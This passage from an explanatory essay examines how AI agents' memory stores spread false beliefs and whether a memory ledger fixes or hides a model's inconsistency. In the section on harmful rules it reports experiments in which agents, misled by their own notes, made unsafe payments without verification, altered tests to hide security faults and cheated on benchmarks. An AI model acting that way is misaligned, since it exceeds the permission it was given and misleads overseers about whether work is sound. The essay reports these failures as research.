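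Larger models did no better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs, and GPT-4o did in 14 of 20. Gemma's store ended mostly false in 10 of 20 runs even when only one record in ten was false at the start, although Gemma copied a lone false record only 3 percent of the time on average in the 220-run experiment. Results may differ widely between the invented companies, which an average would not show. In a related experiment with nine companies, all five models ended with contaminated stores for the same four companies and clean stores for the other five.

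Prior knowledge makes models somewhat less likely to copy false records. When all eight records were false, the models always copied the false figure for an invented company. With real capitals, they copied the false answer 71 percent of the time for the places where their prior knowledge was weakest and 41 percent for those where it was strongest. A model might therefore copy a false ledger entry less often when the entry concerns a popular library it has learned a lot about than when it concerns a company's private code.

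### A consistency gate that rejects the truth

One safeguard is to store a new answer only if it agrees with most of the records the model has just read. This rule helped or made no difference for each of the five models when one in ten of the initial records was false, but it made the outcome worse for all five when nine in ten were false.

In a repeat of the second test with three models, their stores ended up 73, 75 and 93 percent false without the gate, and all about 99.3 percent false with it. The gate removed the differences between the models because it discarded correct answers from those that could still find the truth. In the library example, it would discard Friday's correct warning because four earlier entries record the library as safe.

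This was a very simple gate. Some memory systems also consider how reliable, recent or useful a new entry is, and Chen and colleagues did not test those. But any rule that treats agreement with the ledger as evidence has the same weakness if the model wrote most of the ledger.

Labelling where each record came from didn't reliably help. When most of the records in a store were false at the start, the labels reduced contamination for only two of the five models. One model's copying rate fell from 80 to 22 percent, while another's rose from 31 to 58 percent. Labels helped when they correlated with whether a record was true. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels so they carried no information, the results were closer to those with misleading labels than to those with accurate ones.

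A label such as "written by the model" identifies who wrote an entry, but the model writes both true and false entries. The label therefore helps only if the model or the software also has a reason to trust some kinds of sources more than others.

### How close this is to a real ledger

Chen and colleagues planted the original falsehoods, asked the same question 150 times, and mostly used companies that don't exist. Their results show how an error can spread, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

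Random retrieval also matters a great deal. When the software instead ranked records by similarity to the question, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53 to 3 percent for stores that began with one false record in ten, but rose from 93 to 100 percent for stores that began with nine false records in ten. In a check of this ranking, the software returned the same eight records at every step, so the model never read its newer answers. Similarity ranking therefore tended to preserve the store's initial majority. It couldn't rank true records above false ones on the basis of their truth, because the question contains no figure to compare with those in the records.

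A ledger also doesn't have to store every repetition as a separate record. Under a rule like LEDGER's Restate, repeating Monday's answer on Tuesday would only add a date to Monday's entry. A repeated answer would then gain no advantage from having more records, provided that nothing later treats five dates as five independent pieces of evidence.

### Memories that get worse with rewriting

Many memory systems rewrite their notes as new information arrives, which keeps the record short. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested what repeated rewriting does to lessons drawn from correct solutions in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026). They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model then turned the correct solutions into general lessons and updated those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53 percent of the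 same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons.

Some of the fall could come from choosing puzzles that the model had already solved, since it might have failed a few of them on a second attempt. In a larger test of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 55.1 percent after one round of updates to 38.5 percent after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain that drop, so the later rewrites did further damage.

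Newer models had similar trouble when they managed their own memory over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score is partly luck, because it is the highest of several, so the last column is a better guide. At step 400, Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its memory, GLM 5.2 had returned to its starting score, and the other two did worse than with no memory.

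Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to models combining puzzles that only looked alike, leaving out the conditions under which a lesson applied, or drawing general rules from a few very similar examples. Because each update began from the previous text, an early mistake also affected later updates.

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) followed individual claims through this kind of rewriting. After each action, the agent in the study replaced its whole memory, using the old memory and the latest observation. At one point the memory recorded that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The next version of the memory corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot.

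That claim stayed in the memory for several more updates, even though the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. It then became vague and disappeared, but the agent never recorded that the pot was empty. The location error came back after the agent had corrected it. Choi and colleagues call the survival of an existing false claim "self-consistency bias". A test that only measured agreement between successive memories would count the pot claim as a success.

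The researchers picked this single case afterwards, and the agent used a small model with 3 billion parameters. They also trained versions of the agent with different goals, one of which made the memory less sensitive to changes in the previous memory. The agent trained with that goal completed more tasks, but they didn't measure whether its memory contained fewer errors.

A ledger with separate entries makes such changes easier to see, because a withdrawn claim can't come back without a new entry.

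### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a false entry may not be enough if the model has already acted on it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error can come back:

1. The model infers a faulty rule and stores it.
2. The rule influences what the agent does in a later task.
3. The software saves a record of those actions.
4. The model reads the record and infers a new rule containing the same error.

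For example, the model might store the rule "this library can be shared between threads" and write code that shares it. If the programmer deletes the rule, the code remains. In a later session, the model could read the code and conclude that the library is safe to share. Wang and colleagues found links between older and newer rules that fit this pattern, though such links don't prove that one caused the other.

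They compared four kinds of memory on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. One kept full records of past attempts, another kept only the rules the model had inferred from them, and a third kept both. The fourth, Anti-Persistence, kept the records and their outcomes, wrote fresh guidance for each task when past results suggested it would help, and discarded that guidance afterwards. These are the success rates for Qwen3-Coder-Next:

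| What the memory kept | Household tasks | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of attempts | 84.4% | 50.7% | 43.8% |
| Inferred rules | 84.7% | 38.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 81.9% | 47.0% | 36.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 96.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |

Across three models and three kinds of task, adding stored rules to the records lowered the success rate in seven of nine cases. Anti-Persistence was the best of the four designs in eight of the nine. Some of its advantage may come from choosing when and how to write guidance, which the other designs couldn't do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding that guidance.

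### False entries that pass as evidence

An error that stays in memory may be hard to spot because the model can cite it. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (*MemDoctor*, 2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that handled text and images, then continued the conversation and asked about the affected facts. For comparison, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts.

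With a plausible wrong value planted in its memory, the assistant answered 45 percent of questions incorrectly, compared with 2 percent after a harmless edit. At the end of the conversation, 80 percent of the wrong values were still in memory. The assistant cited the altered record in 97 percent of the wrong answers, so a reader who checked its sources would have found support for almost all of them.

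A planted value raised the error rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory contained the fact, but by only 10 points when another record or image did. Duplicate entries can therefore protect against errors if they come from separate observations rather than repetitions of one answer.

Jiang and colleagues also had the assistant look for the cause of its errors. It checked whether the records it had read supported its answer, then searched the rest of its memory, earlier versions of the records, and finally the original conversation. On a benchmark of 1,711 questions, this process corrected 94 wrong answers and changed 44 right ones to wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7 to 75.6 percent.

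The method worked poorly on wrong values planted in the record. In two thirds of those cases, the assistant found nothing wrong. Even when told that its answer was incorrect, it mostly attributed the mistake to its reasoning instead of the false record. If every version of a record contains the same error, comparing the versions can't reveal it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that finding such errors probably requires a signal from outside the memory.

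### Harmless sessions that produce harmful rules

Errors can also enter a record when a model overgeneralizes a true statement. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. One agent wrote that the user did not want to confirm actions and added the instruction "Just proceed."

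The researchers gave these notes to agents in new sessions with much higher stakes. In one simulated task, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions like this less than 1 percent of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 took them in 66 to 81 percent of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task.

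Across five Claude models, 69 to 94 percent of the notes turned the user's remark into a standing rule. A model that compared 599 notes with the original instructions rated 93 percent of the notes too broad. But a note's breadth didn't reliably predict how much harm it caused, so checking the wording of notes would miss some of the risk.

In another experiment, agents repaired software tests that were out of date, and many wrote in their notes that a failing test should be updated. They later faced correct tests that had caught real security faults. In one case, a permission check gave administrator rights to an unknown type of user. With their notes, the agents hid this fault in 33 of 60 attempts, usually by changing the test to expect the faulty result. Without memory, they hid it in none of 15 attempts.

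Stronger models were not always safer. On a benchmark of coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, notes from the test repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 percent, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 points. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18 to 19 percent. The researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to provoke failures, so these rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in normal use.

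If a user lets an agent delete one file without confirmation, the agent might record that "the user does not want to confirm actions". A check for contradictions would miss this error because no other entry conflicts with it, and recording the user as the source would make the entry look more trustworthy. The entry should include the scope of the permission, for example "on Monday, the user allowed the agent to delete this file without asking again". Software could then refuse to apply the permission to a payment.

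### Checking early

Chen and colleagues tested whether the timing of outside checks matters. In each check, they added a true record to the store in place of the model's answer. They made the checks at the beginning of a run, at regular intervals or at the end. Every store began with nine false records out of ten, and the table shows how many runs ended with mostly false records.

| Number of checks in 150 steps | At the beginning | Evenly spaced | At the end | No checks |
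|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% | 47% |

Adding true records lowers the share of false ones more when the store is small. If 9 of 10 records are false, adding 15 true ones reduces the false share to 9 out of 25, or 36 percent. If 144 of 145 are false, adding 15 true ones reduces it only to 144 out of 160, or 90 percent. Early checks also change what the model reads, and therefore what it writes next.

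Each figure in the table comes from only 15 runs. A larger experiment with 220 runs for each schedule confirmed that early checks worked best, but with 45 checks the gap between early and late checks was about a third smaller than in the original experiment. The checks were always correct, but a real test or document may be wrong.

Late checks can be more effective in a ledger than in this experiment, where a check could only add one true record beside the false ones. If a ledger records that later claims repeated Monday's, one correction can withdraw all of them. It is still better to check Monday's claim before anyone designs a system around it, since withdrawing entries doesn't change code that is already running.

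### Keeping what happened apart from what the model inferred

Original records give the model something to return to when its own notes are wrong. Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to keep a full puzzle solution, delete it or turn it into a general lesson. The agents mostly kept the solutions, and they were twice as accurate as agents that had to rewrite everything. Agents that were not allowed to write general lessons did about as well as those given the choice. The full history eventually becomes too long to use, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will need some form of summary.

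Full transcripts also reduced the harm in most of Liang and colleagues' tests. Claude Sonnet 5 hid broken safeguards in 82 percent of cases when it had its own notes, but in only 1 percent when it had transcripts of the same sessions. But when the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, one of which was harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83 percent of the time with either notes or transcripts. A model can overgeneralize from an exact record as well as from a bad summary.

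A ledger can apply the same separation to its entries:

| Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|
| On Monday, the model said that the library was safe | The library is safe |
| The user allowed the agent to delete one file without asking | The user never wants to confirm actions |
| The code shares one copy between threads | Sharing one copy works |

The software can keep the observations in the left column permanently and have the model redo the inferences in the right column when it needs them. Any inference the software does keep should link to the observations behind it, so that repeating the inference doesn't make it look better supported.

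This doesn't stop every error. The ledger correctly lists the code in the last row as an observation, but that code may exist only because the model once treated the library as safe. The code shows which design the model chose. Testing whether the design works requires running it with many threads at once and checking the data for damage.

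## Whether a consistent record hides an inconsistent model

A model might call the library safe in every session with its ledger on, but call it safe in four sessions out of five and unsafe in the fifth with the ledger off. This is underlying incoherence, meaning inconsistency that shows when someone questions the model without its ledger. Whether it matters depends partly on whether the programmer is relying on the model alone or on the model together with its record.

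### The case for judging the whole system

The answers a programmer gets from an assistant come from the model combined with its instructions, the retrieved entries and whatever checks the software runs. If that combination is accurate and stable, she seems to have little reason to mind that the model would be erratic on its own. An engineer is not unreliable because she looks up a tolerance in her notes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a question about the unit of analysis, since a system can have a capacity that the model alone lacks. Its example is the card game Hanabi, in which cooperation failed without added reasoning and verification steps but play was reasonable with them.

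The philosophers Clark and Chalmers go further in *The Extended Mind* (1998) and argue that some notes are beliefs. They compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to deny that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

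Clark and Chalmers's main argument is that counting the notebook entry as Otto's belief explains his actions more simply. If Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, we would have to mention the notebook in explaining almost everything he does, which would add nothing. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street instead of 53rd by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the difference in belief lies outside their heads. The philosopher Brie Gertler calls this claim about beliefs more contentious than their other claim, that a tool such as a calculator can be part of someone's thinking.

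Four features of Otto's case make the entries in his notebook good candidates for beliefs. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically endorses what he reads, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it earlier. Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial and the fourth debatable.

A ledger only partly meets the requirement of regular consultation. The software may search the ledger before every answer and still miss the relevant entry, as LEDGER sometimes did. Clark and Chalmers say that a personal organiser counts less clearly as part of its owner's beliefs if the owner often acts without it. A similar doubt applies to an entry that the search finds under one wording but misses under another.

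An entry is easy to access once it is in the context. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) sets a stricter standard, treating a store that responds in about 100 microseconds as eligible to be an agent's own working memory and one that takes about 100 milliseconds as an outside service. Clark and Chalmers are more lenient. They describe a woman called Lucy, whose link to her own memory is slow, and say she still has her beliefs as long as she can retrieve them without a struggle.

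Endorsement is harder to judge. Without advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see, which looks like automatic endorsement, but models also abandon visible answers when a user objects. A model might also repeat an entry without vouching for it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is absurd as an assertion, but it makes sense if the speaker is reading the first half from a worksheet and adding a comment. With reasoning turned on, the models accepted such sentences 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was reading aloud, so they can distinguish reading from asserting in someone else's speech. But when a model repeats the ledger entry "the library is safe", the words alone don't show whether the model is reading the entry or asserting it.

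When the extractor gets a claim wrong, for example by dropping a qualifier, the entry fails the requirement of earlier endorsement because nobody endorsed the claim as recorded.

A careful ledger could still be similar enough to Otto's notebook for someone who accepts the argument to say that the whole system has beliefs. That would not make the system reliable, as Twin Otto's walk to the wrong street shows. Automatic endorsement even makes it less reliable, because the system will accept false entries along with true ones.

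### Where the incoherence returns

The case against the ledger starts from the fact that it leaves the model's parameters alone. Wherever no entry applies, the model answers as it would have without a ledger. Suppose two sessions contradict each other on 32 percent of questions without a ledger, and never on questions that an entry covers. If entries cover a share $c$ of the questions, the overall rate of contradiction is

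$$0.32 \times (1-c).$$

With 90 percent coverage, the rate is 3.2 percent. The system seems ten times more consistent to the programmer, and she may trust it accordingly, but the model is as erratic as before on the remaining tenth of questions. She usually can't tell which questions those are, and they probably include most questions about anything new, where she is least likely to notice a mistake.

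An entry can also record a claim without recording its consequences. If a model's context includes the entry "the library is not safe for concurrent use", the model will probably repeat that sentence when asked. It may still write a file in which two threads call the same copy of the library, because no entry mentions that file.

Clark and Chalmers consider a similar objection, that a person's real mental abilities are only those she can take anywhere. They have some sympathy for it, but reply that reliable access matters more than portability and that brains sometimes fail too. This reply helps a ledger only where retrieval is reliable. A language model also differs from Otto, who would presumably say that he doesn't know where the museum is if he didn't have his notebook. A model without the relevant entry usually gives a fluent answer anyway, so the programmer has no sign that the record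 is missing.

Corrections have the same limit. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that an agent's beliefs may be spread over its explicit memory, retrieved text, summaries and parameters, and raises the question of how an agent should revise beliefs held in such different forms. Withdrawing an entry changes only the explicit memory. If the model learned in training that the library is safe, it can still repeat that claim in any session where the software doesn't retrieve the correction.

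### One belief behind sixteen answers

How much incoherence a ledger could hide depends on how incoherent the model is without it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this by testing whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different prompts. Their approach follows the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well by assuming it has beliefs and acts on them rationally.

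The model had to judge three kinds of case: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and the model received 16 separate prompts for each case. Three prompts required an estimate of how likely the event was, and the other 13 required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet at stated odds.

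If $z$ is the inferred degree of belief about a case, their formula for the probability that the model says yes to decision $j$ is

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Smolin and Wilder estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from other cases, so only $z$ could vary from one test case to the next. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief that the patient is ill can only make screening more likely. These limits matter, since a sufficiently flexible formula could fit any behavior at all.

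They then inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and the degree of belief they needed to act changed when the same choice appeared as a bet instead of a medical decision. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

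The best models are therefore more coherent than critics of the ledger tend to assume, at least for single decisions when all the information is in the prompt. Longer conversations are harder, and even GPT-5.6 Terra often gave in to a mistaken user who persisted.

Smolin and Wilder also asked what the beliefs belong to. One candidate is the model's weights, which every session shares. Another is the instance, meaning the weights together with one particular context. They tested this on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 by branching the text:

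1. They took 30 cases of each kind and had the model write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, without settling on a probability.
2. They continued each passage five times, each time asking for a probability. This gave 25 answers per case.
3. They compared answers that followed the same passage with answers to the same case that followed different passages.

The passage before an answer typically explained about half of the variation among answers to the same case, so the weights alone don't determine the belief. This doesn't mean that half of each belief comes from the weights, because the calculation leaves out the differences between cases, on which instances largely agree. In a second experiment, answers given after one passage still predicted decisions made after another, though usually less well than when both came after the same passage.

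These results support the case for a ledger, because an instance reaches conclusions of its own, which disappear when the session ends unless something records them. They also support the case against it, because a ledger records only one of the conclusions the model might have reached. If the model had reasoned differently on Monday, the ledger would now bind it just as firmly to a different answer.

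Several philosophers would attach beliefs to something other than the weights. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities tied to a conversation's thread of memory. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend a related view about the characters that models simulate. They are answering Jonathan Birch's objection that several models may help produce one character's replies, so the replies don't come from a single continuing mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many accounts of belief imply that language agents can have beliefs, although a theory that requires a humanlike internal structure may not.

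On Chalmers's view, a ledger might extend one thread across many sessions, in which case anyone testing the model without the ledger would be questioning a different entity. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help a programmer who gets an answer from a session where the ledger failed to load.

### Disagreement as a warning

Contradictions between a model's answers can help reveal errors. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) started from the idea that a model's answers will agree if it has learned a fact and tend to diverge if it is making one up. They used GPT-3 to generate 238 encyclopedia-style passages about people, then 20 more versions of each. In one variant of their method, they used a language model to check each sentence against the other versions, and counted the sentence as a likely fabrication if few of them supported it. This variant detected false sentences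 better than the methods they compared it with, and required no outside source of facts.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned disagreement into a single number. They sample about ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

$$SE = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$. If eight of ten answers call the library safe and two call it unsafe, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero.

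Researchers often score such a measure by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and older models, but its performance depends heavily on the test. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy alone on its own benchmark, and 0.82 for a detector that combined it with 30 other measurements.

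A ledger can remove this signal. Take a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 percent of independent sessions, and suppose that with a ledger the second session always repeats the first:

| | Both answers right | Both answers wrong | The answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a ledger | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| With a ledger | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Average accuracy is the same in both rows. Without the ledger, however, a wrong answer on Monday has an 80 percent chance of being followed by a correct one on Friday, which gives the programmer a reason to check. With the ledger, a wrong answer on Monday is never followed by a correct one on Friday, and the share of questions the model gets wrong both times rises from 4 to 20 percent.

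Disagreement among a model's answers doesn't reveal every error. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help when a model makes the same error every time, for example because it learned a common misconception. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in ten runs for about 12 percent of its errors on one set of questions. A ledger could make more errors consistent in this way.

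A false statement in the text may have this effect even without a ledger. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it. In four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. Once a false claim is in the text, the model can probably build on it with little uncertainty. Chakrabarti studied single long answers, so it is uncertain how strongly a stored entry would have the same effect.

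Less disagreement can also be a good sign. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measured how uncertain a model was about the state of its task after reading its memory. The model was more accurate when it was less uncertain, and choosing the least uncertain of five attempts improved results without any training. This makes sense, since a memory that contains the relevant facts should make answers converge. But if the memory contains a verdict instead of evidence, answers from different sessions may agree only because they repeat it.

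A stored verdict can also keep a model from finding new evidence. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records "API X failed", becomes less likely to try that service again, and so misses the evidence that it now works. The paper proposes storing a degree of belief instead of a single conclusion. A ledger could do this by sampling the model several times before writing an entry, without showing it any earlier answer, and recording, for example, eight "safe" answers and two "unsafe" ones. It could repeat the sampling later to see whether the split had changed. This would take more computation, but the programmer would still get one stable answer and the software would keep a record of the disagreement.

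### When an inconsistent record is reasonable

The preface paradox, covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, casts doubt on the assumption made so far that consistency is desirable if a system can achieve it honestly. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also knows that long books contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her claims is false. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

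Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006.$$

The statement in the preface is therefore 99.4 percent likely to be true, which makes it the safest sentence in the book.

A program that enforced consistency would make this record worse. BeliefBank's solver, for example, searches for the change that overrides the least total weight. If the weights match the probabilities, marking one of the 100 claims false overrides a weight of 0.95, while rejecting the preface overrides 0.994. The solver would therefore mark an arbitrary claim false, even though that claim had a 95 percent chance of being true.

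David Makinson, one of the three founders of AGM theory, accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he questions the rule that someone who accepts two conclusions should always accept them jointly, and looks for criteria for when a person may keep an inconsistent set of beliefs.

The size of the conflict offers one simple guide. If $n$ statements can't all be true, at least one is false whatever the facts are, so the expected number of false statements is at least 1:

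$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i) \ge 1.$$

When two statements contradict each other, their doubts must add up to at least 1, so "the library is safe" and "the library is not safe" can't both be more than 50 percent likely. With the 101 statements in the author's case, an average doubt of about 1 percent each is enough to reach that total. A direct contradiction between two entries therefore means that at least one is badly supported, and the software should act on it. A conflict that takes a hundred entries to produce may only reflect the ledger's length. It is usually better to leave those entries alone and avoid any plan that depends on all of them being right.

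The calculation assumes that the claims are independent. If all 100 come from one document that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, they are all true with probability 0.95. Software needs the provenance of the entries to distinguish these cases.

### Tests for repair and concealment

A ledger can't repair the model, since it never changes it. It can repair the system if the system's answers become more accurate and fit together even where no entry gives the answer directly. If the answers agree only where the software shows the model what to say, the ledger is concealing the inconsistency. Five tests help to distinguish these outcomes:

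| Test | Sign of repair | Sign of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ledger | Accuracy falls | Contradictions return, but accuracy stays the same or rises |
| Ask about implications that no entry states | The answers fit the entries | The answers vary as they did without the ledger |
| Plant a false entry | The model checks it against other evidence and rejects it | The model repeats and defends it |
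| Compare statements with actions | The model acts on what it says | The model repeats the entry and acts against it |
| Score accuracy beside consistency | Both rise | Only consistency rises |

The contradictions that return when the ledger is removed prove little by themselves. Clark and Chalmers expect a system to become less competent when it loses an external part it relied on, just as a person would after losing part of the brain. It matters more whether the ledger also made the answers more accurate. Many memory experiments include a condition without memory, and it helps to add one with a frozen memory. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) cites a result in which a continually updated memory lowered an agent's accuracy below that of the same agent without memory, while a frozen memory kept accuracy steady. Without the frozen condition, researchers would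 have blamed memory in general for damage caused by the updating.

The propagated conflicts in the STALE benchmark come close to testing unstated implications. With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered most direct questions about whether an old fact still held, but correctly handled fewer than half of the ordinary requests that depended on the answer. CUPMem looks like a partial fix, but a test with only direct questions would have made it look nearly complete.

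Jiang and colleagues planted false values in an assistant's memory, and most of those values were still there after the conversation. Such a test is fair only if the system can discover the error. For example, no model could reject a false entry about a company's private code without access to the code.

Geng and colleagues compared statements with actions as a conversation grew, and Smolin and Wilder compared likelihood judgements with decisions, but neither experiment involved a ledger. Smolin and Wilder's method would adapt well to testing one. A researcher could infer a degree of belief from what the model says with the ledger on, then check whether that belief predicts decisions that no entry mentions. If the belief predicted the model's statements but not its decisions, the ledger would be changing only what the model says.

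BeliefBank improved both accuracy and consistency, while REFLEX raised consistency and left accuracy almost unchanged. By the last test in the table, REFLEX's result is closer to concealment, although the system also shows its chain of reasoning, which a user can check.

### Training the model for consistency

Developers could instead change the model. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to stay in character as a patient, a student or a conversation partner. Models without this training often broke character. For example, a simulated patient with depression became cheerful after a few turns of advice.

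The researchers defined three kinds of consistency and used another language model to score each. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit the persona described in the instructions. Line-to-line consistency is the share of replies that don't contradict an earlier one. For the third, they asked questions about the persona after each turn and compared the answers with the original description. Before training, Llama hardly ever contradicted itself in open-ended conversation, scoring 0.99 on line-to-line consistency, but it often departed from its persona, scoring 0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency and 0.75 on the questions.

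In training, they rewarded each reply that fitted the persona. In new conversations, the persona-fit score rose by 58.5 percent for the conversation partner, 37.6 percent for the patient and 20.6 percent for the student. The improvement lasted as conversations grew longer, and human raters who read some of the conversations also saw a gain.

This is only modest evidence that training can make a model consistent in general. The main score was the measure the training had rewarded, and the results cover the same three roles. Abdulhai and colleagues left consistency across several sessions to later work. They also warn that their reward may penalise a justified change of mind, which could include a simulated patient getting better. Most importantly, the persona was in the instructions throughout, so the model learned to follow a description it could read. That would help it use a ledger, but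 it is different from holding a stable view without a description.

Training one kind of consistency may also leave another unchanged. In the number-guessing experiment, Qwen's picks were steadier, but its answers contradicted each other. The coherence that Smolin and Wilder found in highly capable models seems broader, since their formula, fitted on two kinds of case, accurately predicted a model's decisions on the third. But they compared finished models, so their results don't show which part of training produced the coherence.

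Consistency training could also make errors harder to find. Li and colleagues instead rewarded models for wording the same correct answer in different ways. The models' wrong answers then varied more in meaning, which made them easier to detect. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions, the score of semantic entropy, a measure of that variation, as an error detector rose from 0.73 to 0.84, though ordinary fine-tuning had already raised it to 0.80. Rewarding a model for giving the same answer every time, right or wrong, would probably have the reverse effect.

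One advantage of a ledger over training is that it leaves the model's own inconsistency measurable. A developer can switch the ledger off, ask the model the same question ten times and see how much the answers vary. If training has removed that variation, the developer can see it again only by going back to an earlier version of the model.
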